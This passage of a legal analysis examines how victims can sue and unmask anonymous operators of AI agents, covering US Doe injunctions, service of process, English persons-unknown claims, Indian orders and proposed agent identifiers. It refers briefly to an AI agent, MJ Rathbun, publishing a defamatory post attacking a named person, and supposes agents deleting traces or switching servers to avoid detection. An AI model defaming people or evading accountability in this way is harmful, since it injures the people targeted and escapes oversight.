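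A preliminary injunction can last until the end of the case, but the judge can grant it only after notice to the defendant. The plaintiff has to show that it will probably win and that money could not repair the harm. The judge weighs that harm against what the injunction would do to the defendant and the public. The plaintiff normally puts up money as security in case the order proves wrongful. If the defendant never responds, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment (a win without a trial) and a permanent injunction.

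Microsoft has often used this sequence against unknown criminals. The table compares two of its cases. One concerned the Necurs botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals controlled remotely, and ended with *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2* (2021) in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York. The other is the Florida suit over two malicious programs, Amadey and StealC.

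| Order | Must Doe have notice? | Necurs | Amadey and StealC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | Not if the plaintiff shows specific, urgent harm | 5 March 2020 | 11 June 2026 |
| Preliminary injunction | Yes | 31 March 2020 | 7 July 2026 |
| Default judgment and permanent injunction | Yes | 20 September 2021 | None listed by Microsoft |

In both cases the preliminary injunction came 26 days after the temporary order, just inside the 28 days that two 14-day periods allow. Microsoft filed the Florida case under seal, so the five Does had no warning. The judge granted early discovery on the same day as the temporary order, so the company could seek the operators' names while it shut down their servers.

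A defamation victim would have more trouble getting the first two orders. American courts usually refuse to forbid speech before they have found it unlawful, because such "prior restraints" are especially hard to justify under the First Amendment. Someone in Shambaugh's position might therefore get a subpoena fairly early but have to wait until judgment for an order to take the post down.

### Whom does the order bind?

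Under Rule 65(d)(2), an injunction binds the parties, their "officers, agents, servants, employees, and attorneys", and other persons "in active concert or participation" with any of them. It binds them only if they have actual notice of it.

An AI agent does not seem to be one of the operator's "agents", although a plaintiff might argue that it is. The next category begins with "other persons", which implies that the earlier categories also cover only persons. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* supports this reading because it treats programs as instruments.

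This argument matters little because a judge can forbid the operator to run the software. The Necurs order barred the two Does from "configuring, deploying, operating" the botnet. An order about an AI agent could forbid Doe to run the agent against the plaintiff's systems or to let it repeat a false statement. An operator who knew of that order and left the agent running would personally be disobeying it. The order would have to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, so the plaintiff should list the accounts and conduct involved.

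A person who disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court, and a judge can fine or jail them, but only if someone can find them. If the operator's name comes out later, the plaintiff could ask the court to penalize whatever the operator did after learning of the order. A careful criminal may ignore that risk, but a hobbyist who has left ordinary accounts behind has more reason to worry and may stop without a court order. MJ Rathbun's GitHub account became inactive after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down.

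### Orders that take away domains and servers

The Necurs botnet had infected more than nine million computers. They received some of their instructions by looking up internet domains whose names the botnet's code generated, so running that code on test machines could reveal the names in advance. The final order gave Microsoft a domain that the Does had already registered and directed five domain registries to keep the Does from using any name on a list covering the next 25 months.

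Microsoft obtained a similar default judgment over a hacking group it calls Thallium. In *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-2* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia permanently barred two unidentified people from sending malicious code to Microsoft and its customers. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* describes a 2025 court order in Georgia that helped the company take down or block about 2,300 domains used by a password-stealing program.

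The Amadey and StealC suit used a federal law against organised crime to treat two separately developed programs as one conspiracy because they shared infrastructure. Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) reports that the company disrupted more than 200 servers that controlled infected computers. It did not need a court order for every server, and according to Microsoft's *StealC and Amadey* (2026), it also registered domains itself and notified service providers. American orders do not necessarily reach foreign registries, and Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026) describes how the security nonprofit worked with police to seize domains outside the United States.

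These operations clearly interrupt crime, but less completely than one might infer from the number of servers. Microsoft had linked the two programs to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May, but by the day of the announcement it had cut criminals off from only about 18,000. It expects criminals to rebuild and keeps tracking them. The earlier suits did worse at identifying defendants. The Necurs case closed after 18 months with both defendants still unidentified, and the Thallium judgment was also against two Does.

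A plaintiff may still be able to seek the defendant's name after winning a judgment. Rule 69 allows discovery from "any person" to help enforce the judgment. But the rule is mainly about collecting money, so it may not help a plaintiff who has won only an injunction.

An AI agent may be harder to cut off with a list like the one in the Necurs order. The botnet's code generated predictable domain names, so the registries could block them in advance. An agent needs accounts, a machine and a language model, but its operator can replace any of these with others that nobody could have listed beforehand. If a vendor disables one API key, the operator can enter another vendor's key and restart the agent within minutes. An order listing the agent's current accounts might stop a determined operator only briefly.

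Stopping the agent can also make its operator harder to find. Disabling a key or server warns the operator, who may delete files or abandon accounts, and a canary search no longer works once the agent has stopped reading. A plaintiff who wants to identify the operator should try to secure the records first. In the Florida case, Microsoft asked for an order that would disable the domains and also isolate and preserve everything associated with them.

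A lawsuit meant to stop software occasionally draws the software's operators into court. SDNY Blog describes Google's suit against Dmitry Starovikov and Alexander Filippov, whom it accused of running a botnet. They ignored the complaint until the clerk recorded a default, then appeared and argued that Google had never served them. Judge Denise Cote reopened the case. They then refused to be questioned and withheld their devices, so she punished them with a default judgment and ordered them to pay Google's costs. Google already knew their names, however, and an operator who is still anonymous has much more to lose by appearing.

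### Can a judge give orders to a company nobody has sued?

The victim of an agent might want a court to order a model vendor to disable the operator's key, or a hosting company to stop a server, but neither company is a defendant.

The California Supreme Court's *Hassell v. Bird* (2018) concerned a similar request. Dawn Hassell, a San Francisco lawyer, sued a former client, Ava Bird, over harsh reviews on Yelp. Bird did not respond, and the trial court awarded Hassell $557,918.85 and ordered both Bird and Yelp to remove the reviews. Hassell chose not to sue Yelp because Yelp could have claimed immunity under section 230, a federal law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post.

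The Supreme Court struck out the order against Yelp by four votes to three. Three of the four justices in the majority relied on section 230, because they thought Hassell was trying to get indirectly what Congress had stopped her from getting directly. The fourth, Leondra Kruger, began with a much older rule that courts can generally give orders only to parties. She quoted Judge Learned Hand's remark that a court "cannot lawfully enjoin the world at large". Outsiders may not help a defendant break an injunction, but in her view Yelp was not helping Bird merely by leaving the reviews up.

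Justice Goodwin Liu, dissenting, would have upheld the order because Yelp formats reviews, makes them searchable and turns them into ratings, rather than just storing them. Justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also dissenting, wanted a lower court to examine whether Yelp had worked with Bird or helped her disobey. Goldman (2018), in *The California Supreme Court Didn’t Ruin Section 230 (Today)*, called the long-term implications unclear because no single line of reasoning had a majority. By then, the reviews had stayed online for more than four years after the trial court's order.

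Microsoft avoided this problem in the Necurs case by getting the registries to agree. The order about future domains rested on a stipulation (an agreement filed with the court) and on the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their own decisions. Without an agreement, the result can be different. In *North Face v. Fujian* (2011), a federal judge in New York concluded that the court had no power to make the Public Interest Registry transfer counterfeiters' domains, because the registry was not a party to the case.

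A vendor that refused to disable a key could rely on the same reasoning. The plaintiff's best answer would be that the vendor does more than Yelp did. Yelp left an old review online, whereas a vendor's computers produce new text every time the agent calls the model. A host similarly keeps a rented server running. Once either company knew about the injunction and which customer it concerned, continuing to supply that customer might count as "active concert". The company would reply that it provides the same automated service to everyone and has no part in what Doe is doing. That reply is fairly strong, since selling an ordinary service doesn't usually make a company a participant in a customer's wrong.

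The plaintiff's most practical option is probably to send the court's order to the host or vendor and ask it to suspend the account under its own terms. Many companies would prefer that to arguing about Rule 65. A host can find the server from its network address, but a vendor can act only after someone has linked the agent to a customer account. The vendor can then stop the agent without telling the plaintiff whose account it was, which might satisfy a victim who only wants the attack to end.

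### Serving papers on someone nobody can find

A preliminary injunction and a default judgment require notice, which under the Constitution must be "reasonably calculated" to tell the defendant about the case. Courts have long accepted newspaper notices as a last resort, although few defendants read them. In *Rio Properties* (2002), the Ninth Circuit approved service by email on a foreign business that preferred email and gave the public no easily discoverable street address.

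Judges have since accepted service through websites and social media. Microsoft served the Necurs defendants by email and on a website created for the case. On its page for the Florida suit, Microsoft tells Does 1 to 5 that the page "constitutes service of process" and that they have 21 days to respond before they risk a default.

In the most unusual example, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a federal regulator, sued Ooki DAO in September 2022, accusing it of operating an unregistered trading platform. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose members use digital tokens to vote on how to run a piece of software. The group had no address and its members were mostly anonymous, so the CFTC submitted the complaint through the help chat box on the group's website and posted a notice in its online forum. Judge William Orrick approved this in a one-page order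 from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2022).

Four outside groups objected, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They argued that a DAO is a technology and that nobody can sue or serve a technology. Orrick answered in the *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022) that the CFTC was suing the people who controlled the software, as a group. He thought the chat box and forum were suitable because the group had chosen to communicate with the public through them. Members had also discussed the lawsuit in the forum and voted on how to respond, which was strong evidence that the papers had reached somebody.

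Orrick still wanted the CFTC to do more to notify the group. When the agency mentioned that the two founders held tokens, he ordered it to serve them as well, to provide what an earlier order from the same court called "the best practicable notice". The group did not defend the case, and the court issued its *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* in June 2023.

The objectors had also argued that the CFTC should have sued John Does and used early discovery to identify them. Orrick disagreed because the regulator had chosen to sue the organisation, not its members. Suing the organisation could be useful if several people run an agent under a shared name. California lets plaintiffs sue an unincorporated association of two or more people under the name it uses, though the group must have a lawful common purpose. A single operator is not an association, so the plaintiff would still have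 to sue a John Doe.

### Would a message to the agent be enough?

A plaintiff could try to serve an operator by writing to the agent. With MJ Rathbun, this might have worked, because the agent reported at least some comments to its operator. Orrick cited a New Jersey case in which a judge allowed service through Facebook because the defendant's social media accounts were the only channels of the alleged harm. An agent's GitHub account or blog could likewise be the only channel of the alleged harm.

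But people were reading Ooki's forum, while an agent's messages may have no human reader. The agent might classify a summons as spam, summarise it badly or answer it without telling anyone. A cautious operator may also have set it to ignore instructions from strangers, including a request to forward a document. A reply from the agent would show only that the software had processed the message. Better evidence that a person had read it would include a statement from the operator or a sudden change in the agent's configuration.

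Agency law often treats an employer as knowing what an employee has learned on the job. A plaintiff might argue by analogy that an operator knows whatever their agent has read. The argument is weak if the law regards the agent as a tool, because owning a tool does not by itself mean knowing what information it has received.

Uncertainty about whether Doe saw the papers matters more for contempt than for a default judgment. A judge can enter a default if the method of service was reasonably likely to reach Doe, even if Doe never saw them. An injunction, however, binds only those with actual notice of it. A message that reached only the agent might therefore help the plaintiff get an order transferring a domain, but it would not justify fining the operator for leaving the agent on.

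The safest approach is for the plaintiff to use every available channel, including the agent's email address, comments on its account and blog, and any addresses that the first subpoenas reveal. An address that the operator gave a vendor for billing is especially useful because a person probably reads messages sent there.

### Judges who refuse

Some judges will not grant a default judgment against someone the plaintiff has not identified. In *Jon Beutler v. John Doe* (Nineteenth Judicial Circuit of Virginia, 2016), someone had broken into Beutler's account with the registrar GoDaddy and moved his domain, rat.com, to a British company behind a privacy service. Beutler's lawyers sent subpoenas to companies in eight states, territories and countries without learning who had done it. They then published a notice in the *Washington Times* and asked for a default judgment ordering the registry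 Verisign to return the domain.

Judge Daniel Ortiz refused to issue the proposed order, which he called a "paper tiger", on three grounds. First, Virginia law allowed "John Doe" in such a case only as a placeholder until the plaintiff learned the real name. Second, the state's statute on newspaper notices covered service on a "party", which Ortiz took to mean an actual person, not a fiction. Third, Beutler had not sued Verisign, so the court could not make it act. A Verisign lawyer had emailed "This will be fine" about the order, but that did not change the judge's mind. The subpoenas were also defective because no Virginia lawyer had signed them.

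Ortiz's decision is one state trial court's reading of Virginia law, and it does not bind federal judges. But he also cited the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, which in *Njoku* (2000) threw out damages against five unnamed prison officers because there was no basis for a judgment against an unidentified person. The Thallium judgment came from a federal court in the same state 21 years later. The two federal rulings may be consistent, because damages require somebody to pay, while registries can transfer a domain whoever the defendant is. The botnet judgments are also weak precedents on this point, because nobody came to court to oppose them.

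Judges have also objected to one-sided orders in "Schedule A" cases. In these, a brand owner sues dozens or hundreds of online sellers at once, lists them in a sealed attachment and asks the judge to freeze their accounts before they know about the case. In *Eicher Motors Limited v. The Partnerships and Unincorporated Associations* (2025), the owner of the Royal Enfield motorcycle brand sued 50 sellers. Judge John Kness of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois refused a temporary restraining order. The company gave no specific facts about the harm each seller would cause, and it wanted him to presume that they would all hide their money if warned.

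Other judges still grant such orders. Ten days later, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia froze assets and allowed early discovery in another Schedule A case, *Anagram International, LLC v. Adeyoo* (2025). But in Illinois, where plaintiffs file most of these suits, the rules are getting stricter. The Seventh Circuit has limited what trademark owners can do in cases against foreign sellers, according to Law360's *The Biggest TM Rulings Of 2026* (2026). Goldman's *Judge Kendall Adopts and Enforces a SAD Scheme Standing Order* (2026) reports that the chief judge of Kness's court issued a standing order for Schedule A cases in August.

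Someone suing one operator over one well-documented agent should find it much easier to give specific facts than a company using a template against 50 sellers. Kness also accepted that orders without notice can be appropriate when the plaintiff does not know who the defendant is. But a plaintiff who doesn't know an operator's name may still have a way to contact them. If the agent answers comments, a judge may ask why the plaintiff did not write to it. The plaintiff would then need evidence that a warning would do damage, such as logs showing that the agent deleted its traces or moved to another server when someone noticed it earlier.

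## How do courts outside the United States handle unnamed defendants?

In England, someone can sue "persons unknown" by describing them instead of naming them. Judges can also issue injunctions against them and order innocent companies to reveal who they are. Indian judges often do both in a single order. Foreign procedures matter to the victims of AI agents because the operator, the server host and the model vendor may be in different countries.

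### Descriptions in place of names

England abolished the "John Doe" fiction in 1852, and for most of the twentieth century claimants generally had to name the defendant. The modern practice began with the High Court's decision in *Bloomsbury Publishing Group Ltd v News Group Newspapers Ltd* (2003). Weeks before a Harry Potter novel was published, someone took at least three copies from the printers, and a man offered *The Sun* three chapters for £25,000. The police soon charged four people, but at least one copy was still missing. The judge banned anyone who had offered the book to the newspapers, or who had a copy without permission, from disclosing its contents. He thought a description was good enough if it made clear who fell within it and who did not, even if it turned out to cover nobody or several people.

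The order was really aimed at the press. A newspaper that knew about it and still bought the book would have risked punishment for contempt, so the publisher benefited even if the thief never heard of the order.

Hackers and blackmailers are now common targets of injunctions against unnamed defendants. In the High Court's *HSX -v- persons unknown and others* (2026), a man faced demands for money and a threat to publish private information about him. The order of 18 July described the unknown defendants by an email address, telephone numbers, two Telegram accounts and the bank accounts they had used. It banned them from publishing the information or contacting him. It also gave them 24 hours to disclose what they knew about who had been writing to him, though a blackmailer is unlikely to comply. Eleven days later the High Court (2026) extended the ban until trial. In March, according to the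 law firm Bristows, another judge had extended a similar injunction against thieves who had put a company's data on the dark web after making ransom demands.

Libel claimants have a harder time getting an interim injunction. The High Court's *Nikoletta Read v Claudio di Giovanni & Ors* (2026) concerned a website set up to defame the claimant. Two of the five defendants were persons unknown, described by a WhatsApp number and by the website. The judge thought the claimant would probably prove at trial that the first two defendants were responsible, but still refused an interim injunction. The law firm JMW attributes the refusal to delay and gaps in her evidence. Someone in Shambaugh's position would need to act quickly and bring good evidence that the post was false.

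### Is the operator identifiable?

The UK Supreme Court set the main limit on these claims in *Cameron v Liverpool Victoria Insurance Co Ltd* (2019). In 2013 a Nissan Micra hit Bianca Cameron's car, and the Micra's driver fled. She had the Micra's registration number, but its registered keeper refused to name the driver. She asked to sue "the person unknown" who had been driving the Micra when it hit her car, so that the insurer would have to pay the judgment.

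Lord Sumption, writing for a unanimous court, refused to let Cameron sue the unnamed driver. He distinguished unnamed defendants who can be identified from those who cannot. Squatters in a house are identifiable because anyone can go there and know that the people they find are the ones in the claim. A hit-and-run driver is not, because Cameron's description referred only to something the driver had done, and nobody could tell whether any particular person was the one she meant. Sumption called this problem "conceptual, and not just practical", and held that the driver's own knowledge of who he was did not solve it.

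The distinction depends on service, which gives a court power over a defendant by notifying them of the claim. Any unusual method of service must be reasonably likely to bring the case to the defendant's attention. A claimant can leave papers at the squatters' door, but there is nowhere to leave them for an unknown driver.

An operator described as "the person who published the post of 11 February" looks like the driver. One described as "the person who controls the GitHub account crabby-rathbun" looks more like the squatters, because a message to the account may reach them and their ability to log in distinguishes them from everyone else. The claimant should therefore describe the operator by what they control now. MJ Rathbun's operator could be reached this way for at least six days, since they read some of the agent's reports and then posted on its blog. If the operator abandons the account,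 or only the agent reads its messages, the description still fits one person but the claimant can no longer use it to contact them.

The High Court's *Tippawan Boonyaem v Persons Unknown Category (A) & Ors* (2023) shows that an account may not identify anyone. Boonyaem, an estate agent in Thailand, had sent about 426,000 Tether, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, to people she met through a Facebook account in the name of Suthep Chansudarat. She sued two groups of unknown people, the first being those behind the Facebook account, two telephone numbers and a fake investment website. By then the Facebook account and the website were inactive, and an earlier disclosure order had produced nothing useful. The judge, Richard Salter, compared the people in this first group to hit-and-run drivers and refused to give a final judgment against them.

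He did give judgment against the second group, the people who controlled the cryptocurrency wallets that held the money. He considered them identifiable because they would have to come forward to claim it. An AI agent's operator has a similar reason to come forward only if the agent's account holds something worth keeping. That might be true of an agent that trades cryptocurrency, but a free GitHub account is easy to replace.

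A few months later, in *Mooij v Persons Unknown* (2024), Judge Russen declined to follow this reasoning. The claimant had lost bitcoin and €330,000 to a bogus trading platform. As the law firm HSF Kramer explains, Russen read *Cameron* as a case about whether a claimant can serve the defendant at all. Since a judge had already approved a method of service in *Mooij*, Russen saw no further rule that the fraudsters had to be identifiable before he could order them to pay. The judgment also allowed him to keep their assets frozen. According to RPC's *Summary judgment against persons unknown*, judges in two other cryptocurrency cases gave final judgments against unknown people without discussing the difficulty.

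Russen's reading is logical, but it relies heavily on the earlier decision about service, which a judge usually makes after hearing only the claimant. If the approved method of service had little chance of reaching the fraudsters, the objection in *Cameron* still applies. Neither decision binds other High Court judges, so a claimant suing an operator who has disappeared cannot be sure which one a judge will follow.

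Under a narrow exception in *Cameron*, a judge can dispense with service if the defendant concealed their identity to avoid being served and at least knew that someone had sued or was likely to. MJ Rathbun's operator knew that people were angry, but Shambaugh never threatened to sue, so it would be hard to show that the operator expected a lawsuit.

Canadian judges have been more generous. In *Jackson v Bubela* (1972), which *Bloomsbury* discusses, a woman in British Columbia sued the unknown driver in a car accident as "John Doe" because her limitation period was about to end. The province's Court of Appeal later let her substitute his real name, reasoning that she had always meant to sue that driver and was only correcting a wrong name. Most American federal courts would reject that argument, as the Eighth Circuit did in *Heglund*.

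An English claimant who can describe the operator well enough to identify them may avoid running out of time to sue. Issuing the claim form stops the limitation period, which is one year for libel, and the claimant then normally has four months to serve the form. They can serve it through the account without knowing the operator's name.

### Court papers in a cryptocurrency wallet

English judges have let claimants serve unknown defendants by sending a non-fungible token (NFT), a unique digital item recorded on a blockchain. Fabrizio D'Aloia lost cryptocurrency worth about £2.5 million to people running a fake trading business. In 2022 Mr Justice Trower let him serve them by email and by sending an NFT to the wallets that had received his money. CMS's *English High Court permits service of court proceedings by NFT* reports that only a New York court had allowed this before. Trower thought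 the NFT would improve the chance that the fraudsters learned of the case, according to Blake Morgan's *High Court permits service by non-fungible token (NFT)*. Maitland Chambers describes a case a year later in which a judge allowed service by NFT alone on someone who had taken two digital artworks.

Enyo Law (2022) questions whether dropping a token into a wallet puts the wallet's owner on notice. The doubt is reasonable, since people receive unsolicited tokens and may ignore them as spam. But a token costs little to send, and a claimant can use it alongside other ways of giving notice.

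By the time the High Court decided *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* (2024), D'Aloia knew the name of the customer behind one wallet at Bitkub, a Thai cryptocurrency exchange. He sued the exchange, which had ignored warning signs about her account, but the judge dismissed his claim because his expert evidence did not show that any of his money had reached that wallet. Someone who traces an AI agent to a named customer could fail in the same way if the records do not connect that customer to the harm.

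### Orders that bind people who have done nothing yet

Thirty-eight English local authorities or groups of authorities obtained injunctions between 2015 and 2020 to stop Gypsies and Travellers from camping on their land without permission. By the time the authorities had taken one group to court, another had often replaced it, so they asked for orders against "newcomers", people whom nobody could yet identify and who had not done or threatened anything.

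The UK Supreme Court's *Wolverhampton City Council and others v London Gypsies and Travellers and others* (2023) confirmed that judges can grant injunctions against newcomers, people who cannot be identified when the order is made, but only for a compelling need that other remedies do not adequately meet. The local authority must advertise its application widely, tell the judge about anything a newcomer might say against it, and display the order at the site. The order must not last too long or cover too large an area, and anyone it affects can ask the court to change it. According to Local Government Lawyer, it binds anyone who has notice of it, and so potentially the whole world.

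The operator of an agent that has already attacked someone is not a newcomer, but the decision could matter if other people copied the agent. MJ Rathbun's personality file is public, so anyone could use it to run a similar agent against the same victim. The victim could then argue, as the local authorities did, that the attackers change faster than a court can deal with them one by one.

That argument has two weaknesses. The campers probably had no right to be on the land, but people usually have a right to write about someone, so a judge would have to limit the order to particular false statements or acts. An authority can also put up a notice at the entrance to a field, but there is no equivalent place online where every future operator would see one.

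### Norwich Pharmacal orders

To learn an unknown defendant's name, an English claimant usually seeks a Norwich Pharmacal order, which requires an innocent third party to disclose what it knows. The order is named after a 1970s case in the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. Norwich Pharmacal owned a patent on a chemical used in animal feed, and unknown importers were bringing the chemical into the country without a licence. The court ordered the customs authorities, who had the importers' names, to disclose them, because someone who becomes mixed up in another person's wrongdoing and helps it along, even innocently, has a duty to help the victim.

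The claimant has to satisfy these conditions:

1. Someone has at least arguably committed a legal wrong against the claimant.
2. The claimant needs the information to take action against that person.
3. The company was mixed up in the wrong and facilitated it, so it was more than a witness.
4. The company probably has the information.

Even then, the judge decides whether disclosure is proportionate, considering the unknown person's privacy. GitHub, which hosted the attack on Shambaugh, would clearly meet the third condition. A model vendor probably would too, since its computers produced the text. It is less clear whether a company facilitated a libel if it only processed the card payment for the operator's server.

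The claimant normally pays the company's legal costs and the cost of finding the records, and can try to recover them from the wrongdoer later. This makes companies less likely to resist, but it could make the order unaffordable for someone harmed by a single blog post. In the Boonyaem case, the judge, Salter, first thought the claimant should get the wallet holders' names from the exchanges before asking for judgment, but decided that the cost and delay were out of proportion to the money at stake.

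Until 2022, claimants in England and Wales often could not get disclosure orders against companies abroad, because no rule clearly allowed them to serve the application there. A rule in force since 1 October 2022 lets them do so, with the court's permission, to learn a defendant's true identity or what has become of the claimant's property. They must be bringing a case in England or Wales, or intend to bring one there depending on what they learn. Within weeks, in *LMN v Bitflyer Holdings*, a judge used the rule to order foreign cryptocurrency exchanges to give information to the victim of a hack. But the rule covers only service and gives English judges no way to punish a foreign company that has no staff or property in England. A vendor in California might comply anyway, since American law does not forbid it to give subscriber records to a private person.

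A dispute in Northern Ireland shows what happens when claimants misuse these procedures. Neil and Donna Sands sued the unknown operators of Tattle Life, a gossip forum. In June 2023, according to Judiciary NI (2026), a judge ordered the company XenForo to hand over any information identifying the operators. The Sandses won £300,000 by default that year. Irish Legal News' *NI High Court* reports that they later obtained a similar order against about 26 companies and froze £1.8 million of assets worldwide.

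In May 2026 Mr Justice Humphreys set the judgment aside, as the Judicial Communications Office's *Court sets aside judgment in favour of Neil and Donna Sands* (2026) explains. *Tattle Life* (2026), published by 39 Essex Chambers, one of whose barristers acted for the defendants, reports that the Sandses knew the name and address of the founder, Sebastian Bond, and had not told the court. They therefore had no reason to sue persons unknown or to demand records. They also failed to serve the papers properly, because they emailed a link to the documents instead of attaching them, and nobody opened it.

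A claimant who has clues to an operator's identity, as Shambaugh did, would have to disclose them when asking for an order without notice. The claimant should also attach the documents to any message sent to an agent.

### India's Ashok Kumar orders

Indian courts have issued orders against unknown defendants, whom lawyers often call "Ashok Kumar", since *Taj Television v Rajan Mandal* (2002). Taj's sports channel had the exclusive right to show that year's football World Cup in India, and unlicensed cable operators were showing its broadcasts. Taj could not name them all before the tournament ended, so the Delhi High Court let a court-appointed commissioner enter the premises of unnamed operators and collect evidence. Film companies later used similar orders to make internet providers block pirate sites just before a film came out.

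Since 2023, celebrities have obtained John Doe orders against AI-made fakes. In September 2023, the Delhi High Court barred several named defendants from using AI to exploit the actor Anil Kapoor's name, image and voice for profit. It also barred unknown people from spreading the offending videos. In 2024, the Bombay High Court granted the singer Arijit Singh an order against tools that cloned his voice.

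A single order that the actor Aishwarya Rai Bachchan obtained in September 2025, also in Delhi, combined several remedies. It banned named and unknown defendants from exploiting her identity, including with AI. It required Google to remove the listed links within 72 hours and disclose basic subscriber information about the people behind them, and it directed government departments to have the links blocked. The judge issued it at an early stage, before the unknown defendants could respond. An American plaintiff would need separate orders for the ban and the disclosure.

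Compliance seems good for the listed links and poor for everything else. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the orders for Bachchan and her husband covered 518 links and posts, but Reuters still found similar AI videos on YouTube. It is unclear how often the subscriber information has led to a real person.

Critics have long complained that such orders are too broad. In 2012, after the Madras High Court issued an order to protect a film, internet providers blocked whole websites, including the video service Vimeo, until the court explained that it had meant only specific pages. In 2016 Justice Gautam Patel of the Bombay High Court refused to block entire sites without proof that they contained nothing lawful, and asked for verified lists of links.

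The same objection has arisen in personality rights cases. When the actor Jackie Shroff sued in 2024, a Delhi judge restrained an unlicensed AI chatbot based on him, but would not order the removal of a YouTube creator's humorous video without hearing from the creator. In 2025 Meta objected that many of the posts the director Karan Johar wanted removed were ordinary jokes and comments. Later that year, a Delhi judge hearing another celebrity's case said that future plaintiffs should complain to the platforms before going to court.

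These orders would probably not help someone like Shambaugh much. Personality rights mainly protect the commercial value of a famous person's identity, and the agent attacked him without impersonating him. He would have to sue for defamation, and in 2024 India's Supreme Court warned judges against banning publications before trial except in rare cases.

### An operator, a host and a vendor in three countries

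Suppose an agent defames someone in London, its server is in Germany, its model vendor is in California, and nobody knows where its operator lives. An English court can hear a libel claim against a person living outside the United Kingdom only if England is clearly the most appropriate place for it. A claimant who cannot say where the operator lives may have to prove that England meets this test. Victims of theft can bring claims in England more easily. In a 2026 cryptocurrency case, *Smithers v Persons Unknown*, the court found a good arguable case that the victims had suffered their loss in England because they lived there, according to Bushell, a lawyer at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

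An English injunction has limited force over the two companies. The *HSX* orders apply to the defendants wherever they are, but they apply to non-parties abroad only in limited circumstances. One is when a company is subject to the English court's power, receives written notice at an office in England or Wales, and can prevent the breach. If the German host has no such office, the claimant would have to ask a German court for help.

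To get evidence from the Californian vendor, the claimant can use 28 U.S.C. 1782, which lets an American federal judge order a person or company in the judge's district to provide evidence for a foreign case. The applicant must have an interest in that case, for example as a party. The judge also considers whether the company is a party to the foreign case, whether the foreign court would welcome the evidence, whether the applicant is trying to get around either country's rules, and how burdensome the request is.

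Three South Korean entertainment companies met these conditions in 2024, when they sought the names of the people running some YouTube channels. internetcases reports that the companies had already sued in South Korea over claims that their K-pop groups had plagiarised songs and disguised poor singing. Google was not a party to the South Korean litigation and did not oppose the request, though it kept the right to challenge the subpoena later. The judge gave the channels' operators 30 days to object. In a case about an AI agent, that would be long enough for a model vendor to delete its prompt logs.

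Section 1782 can make American records easier to get for a foreign plaintiff than for an American one. A defamation victim in Chicago generally cannot bring a Doe case in federal court, but one suing in London or Seoul can apply directly to a federal court in California, where many of the relevant companies are based.

That advantage gives Americans a reason to look for a foreign case. Fredric Eshelman, an American pharmaceutical businessman, used section 1782 in 2023 to seek an anonymous American critic's name from Google. A federal judge in California granted the request after hearing only Eshelman's side, but required Google to notify the critic and gave both 30 days to object. ACLU NorCal, a civil-liberties group that represented the critic, calls the application an attempted "end run around the First Amendment". On 21 June it asked the judge to cancel the subpoena, arguing that Eshelman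 had not met the usual unmasking test. He withdrew the subpoena and dropped the case two weeks later, so no judge decided whether he had misused the statute.

The critic kept their anonymity because Google's notice reached them and lawyers took the case. An agent's operator who lives abroad may have less protection if they object, because the US Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreigners outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution. They might have to give up part of their anonymity to prove they are American.

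Even a claimant who knows the operator's name may have trouble enforcing a judgment in another country. English courts will not enforce a foreign judgment if the defendant lacked sufficient notice of the case, so an American default judgment could be unenforceable in England if the only notice went to the AI agent. A 2010 federal statute stops American courts from enforcing a foreign libel judgment unless the foreign court protected speech at least as much as the First Amendment would have, or the defendant would also have lost under American law. An English claimant who traces an agent to an operator in Ohio may therefore have to prove much of the case again.

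## Would compulsory agent identity, or suing someone else, close the gap?

Subpoenas and Norwich Pharmacal orders can only produce records that someone has kept, and few laws require an agent's operator to give anyone their real name. Lawmakers could require a record of who operates each agent. They could also let the victim claim compensation from someone easier to find.

### Identifiers for agents

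An early proposal, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) by Alan Chan and colleagues, would give each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, much as a registration number identifies one particular Boeing 747. People dealing with the system could use the identifier to look up information about it, including whom to contact if it malfunctions. Chan and colleagues thought identifiers were most justified for systems that can do a lot of damage, for example by moving money or contacting people. A cryptographic key alone doesn't prove who the operator is or which program is running, so later designs add a biometric check of the operator and a cryptographic proof of the program.

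An identifier can be a number instead of the operator's name, and it would still suit a Doe plaintiff well if the issuer knew the name. In the MJ Rathbun case, three rounds of subpoenas would have taken about 135 days. If the agent's GitHub profile had carried such a number, the plaintiff could have sent the first subpoena to the issuer and had the name by about day 59.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use the term "thin identity" for a link between every action an AI takes and the human it acts for. They compare it to the know-your-customer rules that require banks to identify their customers. Thin identity is enough for a Doe plaintiff, but they also want "thick identity", which means identifying AI agents as distinct, lasting actors with their own goals, so that the law can punish and reward the agents directly.

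Their solution is the "A-corp", a legal entity that AIs run but identifiable humans own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An AI would act for it by presenting a digital certificate, and anyone could trace a certified act to the owners. An act without a certificate would not legally count as the A-corp's, so a careful business would insist on seeing one before signing a contract. But an agent can defame someone or break into a server without presenting a certificate, so the proposal would be much more reliable at identifying the people behind agents that trade than those behind agents that defame or hack.

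Websites could narrow this gap by refusing agents without identifiers. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, Harvard law lecturer Jordi Weinstock imagines a banking site that turns away any agent without the equivalent of a dog collar naming its owner. A shop might let unidentified agents browse but not buy. Refusing them should work for banks, which already check their customers. It would be harder for GitHub, because an operator could present the agent as a person.

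### Customer checks and logs

Lawmakers could instead require model vendors and server hosts to verify each customer's identity and keep enough records to connect an agent's actions to an account. If every vendor had held a verified name, the search for MJ Rathbun's operator could have ended when the vendors answered on day 97, without the subpoenas to the payment company and the internet provider.

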